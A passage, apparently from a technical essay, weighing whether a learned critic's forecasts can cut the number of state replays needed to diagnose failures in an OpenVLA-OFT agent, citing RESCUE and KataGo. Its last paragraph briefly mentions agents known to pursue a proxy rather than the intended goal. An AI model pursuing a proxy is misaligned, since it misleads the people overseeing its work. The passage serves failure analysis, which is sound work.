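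The critic might also reduce the number of replays. *RESCUE* ran 128,340 continuations from 10,083 saved states. A full OpenVLA-OFT episode had 28 of these states, so testing only the three before the largest fall in a critic's forecast would remove almost 90% of the replays. This would help only if the forecast fell soon after the mistake. With a critic like KataGo's, whose forecast stayed high until just before the capture, the search would have to start much earlier.

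False alarms matter less in this role. In *RESCUE*, even a detector that detected every failure immediately could interrupt only about 2% to 3.3% of successful runs before the unnecessary resets outweighed the time saved. An alarm that only selects logged episodes for later testing doesn't interrupt anything, so a false one wastes some computing time and an engineer's attention.

The argument for keeping the critic seems stronger when it already exists, the reward is observable and the agent produces more episodes than anyone could replay. When engineers have only a few failures to examine, they can test all of them, and the critic adds little. No published experiment seems to have compared the two approaches on agents known to pursue a proxy, so it is unknown how much testing a retained critic would save.
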